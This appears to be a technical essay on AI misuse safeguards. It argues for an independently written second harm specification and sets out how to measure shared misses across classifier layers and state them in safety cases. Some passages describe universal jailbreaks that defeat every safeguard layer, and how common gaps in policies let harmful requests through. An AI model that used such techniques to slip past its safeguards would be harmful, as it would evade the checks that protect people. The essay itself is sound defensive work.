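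A usage policy can cover subjects as different as weapons and fake reviews, and a developer can choose differently for each. For most subjects, one carefully maintained policy is probably the best use of the money. A missed fake review, for example, does limited harm, the developer can correct the rule once it notices the mistake, and a second set of bans would mostly annoy harmless users. Even for these subjects, it makes sense to have someone else draft the riskiest parts independently and then merge the drafts, because this costs far less than training and maintaining another set of classifiers.

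The case for keeping a second policy is strongest where a single successful misuse could do severe, irreversible harm and where people are likely to search for gaps. Help with biological and chemical weapons fits both conditions. The subject is also narrow enough for a second team to cover, and the extra bans affect few enough legitimate users that a developer could review their cases individually. If possible, the second team should draw its list of hazards from a different source than the first team did.

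A safeguard with a different function, where one is available, is usually better protection than a second specification, because it can work even if every author has overlooked the harm. A company whose agents can spend money or control equipment should limit those powers before it pays for another document about how they may be used. But when the model's answer is itself the harm, there may be no later step at which to stop it. Meta's standards, for example, allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, which involve no purchases or tools. A check on the user's age might help, but only if somebody had already decided that these conversations were unacceptable. For such harms, the main protection against a bad rule is a second judgment about what the model may say, preferably from people who don't answer to those who approved the first.

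## Writing a second specification and running it beside the first

A developer that wants a second specification for a dangerous subject has to keep it separate from the usage policy at every stage, from the list of hazards to the labels on the training data, because copying from the policy at any stage can give the safeguards the same gap again. No AI company appears to have published an account of doing this from start to finish, but software engineers have worked out some of the steps, and AI developers have tried others.

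### Choosing a source and writing the document

A derivation record should show where the policy's authors found the hazards they listed, so the second team can start somewhere else. If the household chemistry company took its forty substances from reference books, the second team could begin with a poison center's case records. It could also do a hazard analysis of the kind Mylius describes, or search public incident databases or the developer's usage logs.

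Incident databases are useful because companies have little influence over what goes into them. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents, about two-thirds of them from a database built on news reports. They compared 1,901 of these with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to US investors. In half of the cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident and did not disclose it in its next filing. The filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. Companies write these filings for investors, so the figures don't measure gaps in usage policies, but they do show how much a document written for one kind of reader can leave out.

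Usage logs record what people actually ask for. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool of that name, which Anthropic uses to group conversations with Claude by topic. Anthropic ran it after releasing a model that could operate a computer desktop, because it expected to have missed some risks. A chemist might notice a group of questions about boiling down one new cleaning product. But Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it would probably miss a single attempt at something catastrophic.

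The second team needs a short brief on what the product does, who uses it and which hazard to cover. Both specifications could share any error in the brief, so it should not suggest categories. If it asked for "a list of dangerous substances", the team would write another list, when a rule about heating might work better. Usage policies are public, and many qualified people will have read the developer's. The developer can look for authors who haven't, and record which authors have read it.

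The team will have questions for the people who wrote the policy, and Boeing's programming teams lost their independence through questions like these. A coordinator who writes neither document can log each question and decide how to handle it, much as the coordinating team does in the process Avizienis describes. If the team asks whether the assistant can read a photograph of a label, the coordinator can answer. If it asks whether a certain product is dangerous enough to forbid, the team has to decide for itself. For questions in between, such as whether the company plans to sell the assistant to schools, the coordinator can answer in writing and enter the answer in the derivation record as a shared source.

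Unless a hazard is urgent, the coordinator should also withhold the questions from the policy's authors until the second draft is finished. A question about newly launched products would point them to the velmarin gap, and the developer could no longer tell what each team would have found alone. In N-version projects, by contrast, the coordinator sends every team the revision when one team finds a problem in the specification, Bishop explains. That makes sense when all the teams are supposed to follow one document.

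### Building one layer from it

Applying the second specification to one layer is enough to start with, because any single layer can stop a request. An output classifier is a good candidate, since it can block an answer and may have access to the whole conversation. A model that reads a written policy is the easiest to set up, because the developer only has to give it the new text. Refusal training is a poor choice, since the main model would have to learn two sets of rules that sometimes conflict.

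The new layer also has to receive the relevant conversations. If a lightweight screen trained on the usage policy selected which conversations to pass on, the new layer would never receive Velmarin questions, and the second specification would make no difference.

Everything the layer learns from should come from the second specification, including the sample requests, the labels and the cases used to set its threshold. Developers can easily overlook this during quality control, when they often have a model remove badly labeled examples from the training data. If that model works from the usage policy, it will delete examples that label velmarin advice as harmful, because those labels conflict with the policy.

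### Comparing the two on the same traffic

At first the new layer can run without blocking anything, classifying the same sample of conversations as the old layers. Anthropic made a similar comparison with Clio. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, and the researchers compared each topic group's average score with the share of its conversations that the company's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material, which the model rated as concerning. They also flagged harmless résumé advice and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters.

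The policy already forbade the translations, so these were classifier mistakes. When two layers follow different documents, a disagreement between them can have four causes.

| Cause | How to recognize it | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation fault | A layer's verdict departs from its own document | A classifier misses a misspelled substance that its document forbids | Repair the layer |
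| Ambiguity | Careful readers of one document disagree about what it requires | Readers differ on whether a rough temperature counts as "detailed instructions" | Settle the wording |
| Policy gap | The documents differ, and outside experts side with the second specification | Only the second specification forbids boiling down velmarin | Correct the policy and every layer built from it |
| Error in the second specification | The documents differ, and outside experts side with the policy | The second specification forbids boiling vinegar to descale a kettle | Correct the second specification |

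It makes sense to check for these causes in this order, because only the last two need experts. A reviewer can find an implementation fault by applying each document to the case by hand, without deciding what is harmful. The experts should be people who wrote neither document.

Ambiguity may account for many of the disagreements. When Berlin and Swanda gave three leading models the same detailed definitions of three harms, 191 disagreements remained. They checked a sample by hand and found that most were ambiguous, with each model citing a different passage of the same document. A person could settle such a case only by deciding for themselves how suspicious to be of the user. Other disagreements were easier to fix, and small corrections to particular passages raised the F1 score of the harassment definition from 0.47 to 0.65.

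Reviewers should also read a sample of the conversations that both layers passed, because a gap common to both documents produces no disagreement.

### Merging without making the documents alike

A developer that confirms a dangerous gap has to correct the policy, even though this makes the two documents more alike. It can limit this effect by adding rules from the second specification to the policy without showing the second team the policy's text or telling them which of their rules were new.

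After the corrections, the policy contains everything useful that the second team has found so far, so the second specification then helps mainly through what that team adds next. A developer that pays for the document once and then dismisses the team gets a good review of its policy, but not a lasting second line of defense. In the household example, somebody would have to keep reading the poison center's new cases.

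The developer should repeat the comparison whenever either document changes, and can reuse the sorted disagreements as test cases. Updates need as much care as the original text. According to Bishop, only two common faults in the six-language flight-control experiment came from the specification, and both were procedural. One was caused by illegible text and the other by a failure to act on a change to the specification.

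### How separation is lost

Two teams that work separately can still get their ideas from the same language model. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined more than 70 models and found that even models from different companies often gave very similar answers to open-ended questions. If both teams ask a model to list the dangers of household chemicals, they may get much the same list.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of this. In the original paper's best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers supposedly fell into two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues instead found one dominant comparison and a long tail of rarer ones. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, though they leave open whether the broader claim is true. Neither paper tested lists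 of hazards. If such lists follow the same pattern, a model's first answer will mostly contain the obvious hazards, and a team may find the rarer ones by asking repeatedly in different ways.

Using models from two companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because all the errors are measured against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who always answer 50% have identical errors whatever their reasons. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) offers better evidence because it measures how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They often did, especially when they had the same developer or architecture. More accurate models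 also agreed more on their errors, so choosing the best model from each of two companies may be a poor way to get different mistakes.

The same problem can arise later if one model generates the training examples for both layers, because neither set will cover subjects outside that model's knowledge.

People can also be a shared source of errors. Ron and colleagues note that programmers with the same training or reference materials tend to misread a specification in the same way. Few people know much about chemical weapons, so two teams may consult the same experts. The developer can at least ask for experts with different backgrounds, such as a doctor who treats poisonings for one team and an industrial chemist for the other.

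A public taxonomy can introduce the same omissions even if nobody copies the policy. Berlin and Swanda point out that popular testing tools include HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and that anyone who relies on these tools adopts its categories. HarmBench's documentation does not define the exact boundaries of those categories. Checking a finished draft against such lists for omissions is safer than using one as the outline.

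Finally, a team can lose the separation between specifications by merging them to remove contradictions. Berlin and Swanda began with three texts on harassment: a public description, a workbook for human labelers and the prompt for a classifier. The texts contradicted one another on points such as whether criticism of a public figure's work counts as harassment. The team settled each contradiction and now generates its prompts, labeling guidelines, documentation and tests from a single text. This makes the labels much more consistent. But comparing the texts where they disagreed could have exposed mistakes in them, and an error in the merged text now reaches the tests as well as the classifier.

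A developer could list a harmless invented substance in its internal labeling guide, much as mapmakers sometimes add a fictitious street to catch anyone who copies their maps. If the name turned up in the second specification or its training data, the developer would know that someone had copied from the guide.

### A constitution written by the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented case of separately written AI rules, an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology. The researchers asked 1,002 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. After moderation, 275 statements remained. The researchers kept the ones with the most support across opinion groups until they had 95 distinct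 ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic was then using for Claude.

About half the concepts appeared in both documents. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what the model should do, while Anthropic's more often described what to avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% for the public's version and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence, while Anthropic's declined to answer. So replacing about half of the ideas changed some answers noticeably, but most of the overall scores barely changed.

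The two documents were only partly separate. To give participants examples, the researchers wrote 21 opening statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. They think, plausibly, that this made little difference among 275 statements. The training prompts are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the experiment as a template for safeguards. Both models trained on the same collection of harmful requests, so a harm missing from that collection was missing from both models' training, whatever their constitutions said about it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that prompts tailored to the public's principles might have worked better. They did not count the harmful requests that both models answered.

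Anthropic has since replaced its short constitution with a 79-page one from January 2026. The California Law Review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes the new constitution.

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw a series of prompts and ranked four possible answers to each one. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec and agreed with people about 80% of the time. The disagreements led to proposals, which OpenAI sorted into clarifications, where people wanted what the Model Spec was already meant to say, and changes of principle. OpenAI adopted some proposals and deferred or rejected others.

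The project reviewed one document and did not create a second. OpenAI chose the prompts, so participants had little chance to raise a subject that the company had overlooked. The project still offers a useful lesson about sorting disagreements, because a researcher who read people's comments noticed that they cared about indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed.

### How much policies differ

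Companies also write their usage policies at least somewhat separately, and researchers have compared them. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) analyzed, line by line, 16 company policies from nine AI developers and eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China. It found 314 categories of risk. Every company prohibited harassment, but none named more than six of its 11 forms, which included bullying, threats and publishing someone's private details. Only Stability AI's policy covered non-consensual nudity. A 2023 White House order warned against using AI in ways that undermine workers' rights or worsen their jobs, but no company's policy mentioned this.

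Later comparisons also found that usage policies share some basic rules but differ on others. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) looked at five providers. All five prohibited inciting violence, and all but xAI prohibited bullying or humiliating people, but only Anthropic and OpenAI discussed weapons development. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compared the rules for five families of downloadable models. All five covered harm to others, breaking the law and deception. DeepSeek's also restricted military use, and Gemma's restricted sexually explicit content.

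A general ban on harassment covers publishing someone's address even if the policy never mentions it, so a category missing from one policy isn't always a gap. The size of the differences also depends on how many categories researchers use. Allmendinger and colleagues found that 50% of incidents were of an undisclosed type when they used 24 types of risk, but 42% when they used seven broader ones.

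Safeguards built from very different documents may still miss the same requests. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) had two language models each infer a set of principles from the same records of human preferences. The two sets differed substantially in content, but a judge model using them to predict preferences it had not seen was right 65.7% of the time with one and 66.0% with the other. The paper chose this pair because the scores were so close, so the result shows only that this can happen. Two sets with equal scores may also make different mistakes. Only a case-by-case comparison of what each safeguard misses would show whether the misses differ, and neither AIR 2024 nor the later policy comparisons made one.

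### What a second specification costs

Take the earlier example of three layers with a shared gap that holds 2% of harmful requests, where each layer independently misses 10% of the rest. The joint miss rate is about 2.1%. Suppose the developer rebuilds one layer from a second specification that covers 70% of the gap. All three layers still miss the other 30% of the gap, which is 0.6% of harmful requests. In the covered part, the rebuilt layer misses 10%. The new joint miss rate is

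0.006 + 0.014 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.1³ = 0.00838,

or about 0.84%. This assumes that the second specification has no gaps elsewhere, but a few would hardly matter. If it omitted a different 2% of harmful requests, the other two layers would catch nearly all of them, and the rate would be 0.86%.

The rebuilt layer will also block some harmless requests that the old one allowed. Suppose the service receives a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones a day, and the share of harmless requests blocked rises from 0.5% to 1.5%.

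| Per day | All layers follow the policy | One layer follows the second specification |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that get through | 2.1 | 0.84 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 5,000 | 15,000 |

The change stops about 1.3 more harmful requests and blocks 10,000 more harmless ones, or about 8,000 harmless requests blocked for each harmful one stopped. That would be absurd if the harmful requests were for fake reviews. It might be acceptable if a harmful request could lead to a mass poisoning, although people blocked that often may move to a less careful service.

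Narrowing the second specification greatly reduces the number of harmless requests it blocks. Suppose it applies only to conversations about heating or mixing chemicals, which make up 2% of harmless traffic, and blocks an extra 1% of those. It would then block an extra 200 harmless requests a day instead of 10,000. It could still stop the same 1.3 harmful ones if they all concern that subject and the screen that selects the conversations is broad enough to include them.

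The developer could also keep its three old layers, run the new one beside them, and send anything that only the new layer flags to a person. If the new layer still flags 10,000 harmless requests a day and each takes three minutes to review, the developer would need more than 60 full-time reviewers. Only about one flag in 8,000 would come from the gap, and tired reviewers might well miss it. Reviewing a random 5% would take about three people, and they would see a request from the gap about once every 16 days. The new layer wouldn't block anyone by mistake, but about 20 requests from the gap would get through before the reviewers saw one. Grouping similar conversations first, as Clio does, could shorten the wait, because several velmarin questions would probably end up together.

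Review therefore suits hazards where a delay of a few weeks is tolerable. For the most severe hazards, the new layer has to block first, and a person can correct its mistakes afterward.

The two specifications can also contradict each other. Always following the stricter rule is simple, but it could get someone hurt, as in the earlier case of the user who needs to clear velmarin fumes from a kitchen. The developer needs to decide in advance which duties, such as giving first aid, override a ban, and name someone to settle other conflicts quickly.

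Users need one set of rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that a readable public document gives more people something concrete to examine, question and improve. Safeguards written from a secret second specification would block users for things the public policy allows, and users would have no way to know why. Publishing both specifications would leave users to work out which one applied.

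One solution is for the developer to publish a single policy that says which subjects get stricter checks and how to appeal. The developer would add bans from the second specification that pass review and drop the rest. The second team could keep its own sources, drafts and training data, since users need to know the rules but not which team thought of them.

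## Stating and judging the independence claim in a safety case

A developer that relies on several layers of safeguards may have to convince others that the safeguards are good enough. It can do this with a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes safety cases to address AI misuse and takes its definition of a safety case from a British military standard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

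A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones. For the household chemistry assistant, the broad claim might be that the assistant does not noticeably increase poisonings. A narrower one might be that no more than 0.1% of harmful requests get past all three layers. If the developer's only evidence is that each layer misses 10% of harmful requests, the developer also has to claim that the layers' misses are independent. This claim is easy to overlook because the three miss rates look like enough evidence on their own.

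Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for advanced AI tend to start too late. Developers finish a system, test it, and argue that it is safe because they found no serious problem. Aircraft engines are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and tests are only part of the argument for their safety. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, agree that testing is not enough and that engineers need to know how a system works and fails. A developer should therefore be able to explain why its safeguard layers would fail on different requests, which is much easier if it has kept a derivation record from the start.

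### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much protection a layer adds. The table ranks five claims a developer might make about two layers and gives wording for each that stays within the evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Suggested wording |
|---|---|---|
| The layers use different mechanisms | A description of each layer | "One layer matches text patterns, and the other is a language model." |
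| No shared misses were detected | Results for both layers on the same cases | "None of the 129 harmful cases we tested got past both layers." |
| The joint miss rate is below a stated figure on stated cases | Enough cases, with right answers that don't come from the policy | "For cases like these, we are 95% confident that fewer than 2.3% get past both layers." |
| The layers do not share a specification | A complete derivation record, and evidence that the authors worked separately | "Two teams wrote the specifications from different lists of hazards. Both received the same brief." |
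| The layers fail independently | A test precise enough to rule out any association that matters, and a reason to expect the same on other cases | "For cases like these, the odds ratio is between 0.5 and 2, with 90% confidence." |

A developer could truthfully make the first claim about Anthropic's probe and exchange classifier, even though both depend on one list of forbidden content. The second claim is ambiguous because it could mean that no cases got past both layers, or that no more did than expected by chance. It is also easy to meet with a small test, so it should state the number of cases tested.

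The third and fourth claims do not imply each other. Two layers built from one policy can have a very low joint miss rate on a test that contains no velmarin requests, and two separately written specifications can both omit velmarin. The fourth ranks higher because it gives some reason for confidence about untested requests. For a severe hazard, a developer should try to establish both.

Independence is the hardest claim to establish, and a safety case can often do without it. Developers need it only if they multiply the safeguards' separate miss rates, and they can measure the joint miss rate directly instead. Exact independence is also unlikely, because some requests are harder than others for any safeguard. The suggested wording therefore gives a range, but none of Yang's pairs of layers passed a test of even this weaker claim.

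### How many cases a figure needs

If the true joint miss rate is p, the chance that n randomly drawn cases include no joint miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Yang's rule-and-judge pairs, with no joint misses in 129 harmful actions, therefore support a rate below about 2.3%. (The 2.8% given earlier is the top of a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at that end instead of 5%.)

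The table shows roughly how many cases a developer needs for a given claim, depending on how many joint misses turn up.

| Claimed joint miss rate | No joint misses | One joint miss | Two joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The developer should choose the number of cases in advance so that it can't keep adding cases and stop when the results are favorable. To be likely to pass, the safeguards also need a true joint miss rate well below the claimed 0.1%. The chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a joint miss is only 22% if the true rate is 0.05%, and 74% if it is 0.01%.

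The cases also have to differ from one another. Suppose a developer takes 100 harmful requests and has a model reword each one 30 times. If the layers treat all versions of a request alike, the 3,000 cases provide no more evidence than the original 100, and a clean result supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3%.

These bounds apply only to cases like the ones tested. Yang's 129 actions came from the set the developers had used to tune the rule layer. On 87 harmful actions from subjects that the default rules did not cover, the rule layer and the judge both missed one to three, depending on the judge. Three joint misses in 87 cases support only the claim that the joint miss rate is below about 9%. And if every case comes from the usage policy, even 30,000 clean results provide no evidence about velmarin.

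### The beta factor

Engineers who cannot show that two channels fail independently still need a number for how often both will fail. The standard treatment in reliability engineering uses the beta factor (β), the chance that the cause of one channel's failure takes out the second channel too. If each of two channels fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers failures with a common cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. For the household assistant, 20 of each layer's 100 misses concern velmarin, so β is 0.2. The formula gives 2% + 0.64% = 2.64%, almost the same as the 2.65% worked out earlier.

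Adding layers that all have the same weakness shrinks only the second term. Layers that each miss 10% therefore cannot reach a joint miss rate of 0.1% unless β is below 1%, however many there are. A developer that claims 0.1% for such layers is in effect claiming that fewer than one miss in a hundred has a cause common to all the layers.

Two of Yang's AI judges shared 29 of their 59 misses, so if one missed an action, the other had a 49% chance of missing it too. This figure covers every shared miss, including those due to chance, hard cases or similar training, so it only resembles a beta factor.

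Of the 59 harmful actions that one judge missed, the rule layer also missed seven, or 12%. The rule layer missed 13% of all harmful actions, so chance alone would explain the overlap. Treating the 12% as a beta factor would assume a common cause without evidence. Measuring β requires tracing each shared miss to its cause, much as Knight and Leveson traced their programs' failures to particular faults.

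The 49% can still summarize the test, since multiplying it by the judge's miss rate of 10.5% gives the measured joint miss rate of 5.2%. But a developer cannot tell from it whether rewriting the policy would help.

### OpenAI's argument

In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI argues that people trying to obtain dangerous material would have to get past both the model's refusals and every other safeguard around it. This fairly describes how the safeguards fit together for content that OpenAI forbids, but it doesn't establish how hard it is to get past them all, since one technique may defeat several layers at once. For content that the policy and taxonomy leave out, there may be no safeguard to get past.

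OpenAI also makes the more careful claim that users cannot cause severe harm through the routes described in its threat model. This explicitly limits the argument to those routes. OpenAI still mostly assumes that the policy is correct. It had several groups attack the safeguards, but it dealt with possible mistakes in the policy by judging that a cautious policy was more likely to block too much than too little.

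For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. The best one it found let an attacker complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks with every safeguard switched on. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, that attack no longer succeeded, but this result applies only to that attack. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests, often within hours, and expects to find more. A universal jailbreak that gets past every layer is a deliberately built common cause of failure, and a beta factor estimated from ordinary requests would not account for it.

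The GPT-5.6 card also gives some figures from which an auditor might learn how much two checks overlap.

| Share of dangerous cases caught | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Generation | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |
| Expected overall if the two checks miss independently | 98.7% | 94.9% |

The last row is a calculation that assumes the figures come from the same cases and that a catch by either check counts as a catch overall. OpenAI does not say whether these assumptions hold. If they do, checking prompts as well as generations adds less than one percentage point to the catch rate in cybersecurity. Some overlap would be unsurprising, because OpenAI uses one monitoring system for both. An auditor could settle the question by asking for case-by-case results.

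### A worked safety case and official guidance

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a full argument for an imaginary developer whose safeguards include refusal training, input and output classifiers, and account bans. They assume that separate attempts at misuse are independent, but they don't need to assume that the safeguards are, because a red team attacks the whole system, apart from the bans, and the developer records how long it takes to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. If the refusal training and the classifiers share a weakness, the red team can exploit it, which will shorten the recorded times.

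The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so developers may test some separately and combine the results. Combining them can introduce an unnoticed independence assumption. Clymer and colleagues largely avoid this when evaluating account bans. The system notifies red teamers when it would have banned them, and the developer adds the time they would need to get around the ban. A request that no classifier flags triggers no ban, so it adds no time.

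This safety case partly tests the policy. Experts on the threat write the harmful requests and keep them from the team that builds the safeguards. If the policy doesn't cover one of those requests, the red team will probably get an answer quickly, and the estimated risk will rise. But the only evidence that the requests are representative is the experts' own assessment. If the same experts also supplied the threat model behind the safeguards, the requests and the threat model could have the same omissions.

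Another weak point arises when the real requests are too dangerous to show to a red team. Clymer and colleagues let the developer use safer substitutes if it can justify them, for example by showing that it trained its safeguards to refuse the substitutes as thoroughly as the real requests. Testing with substitutes can show how well the safeguards resist attack, but not whether they omit a real danger, because the developer deliberately trained them to cover the substitutes.

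The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, relies more heavily on the policy. In its first step, the developer states what the safeguards must achieve, and it suggests deriving these requirements from documents such as safety frameworks or usage policies. For instance, a ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. If the policy omits a harm, a developer that follows this suggestion may never write a requirement for it, in which case the tests in the later steps will not cover it.

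The same guidance partly addresses this problem by recommending that developers state their assumptions and that outsiders gather or assess the evidence and review the final justification. A developer could therefore list "our policy covers every severe harm within its scope" as an assumption and ask reviewers to try to disprove it. A hazard analysis done before the first step would help more, because it could add missing requirements before anyone built or tested the safeguards.

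### Questions for an auditor

Six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An auditor reading a safety case that depends on several layers could ask the following questions.

| Question | Answer that should fail the claim |
|---|---|
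| Does the argument multiply separate miss rates? | Yes, and nobody has run the layers on the same cases |
| Which documents and data do the layers have in common? | None, because the layers use different kinds of model |
| Who decided which test cases were harmful? | The policy's authors, or a model that reads the policy |
| How many different cases did you test, and when did you choose the number? | Too few for the figure claimed, or whatever number gave a good result |
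| Does a flag for human review count as a catch? | Yes, although users receive the answer before anyone reviews it |
| What caused each shared miss? | Nobody has examined them |
| Who has searched for harms that the policy omits? | Only the people who wrote it |
| Which version of each model and document did you test? | Whichever was current at the time |

Asking the last question can uncover mistakes the developer doesn't know about. When Yang requested one version of a Claude model, an older version answered in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign was the log field recording which model had replied. Such a change can matter a lot. Of the 560 harmful actions, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21, though the older model also raised many more false alarms.

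An auditor who rejects a claim of independence can still accept a weaker claim about the joint miss rate. Suppose the household chemistry company claimed a joint miss rate of 0.1% by multiplying its layers' individual miss rates, but has tested the layers together on only 300 suitable cases, with no joint misses. It can then claim a rate below 1% for similar requests. It also has to show that the assistant would be safe enough at a 1% rate, ten times its original figure.
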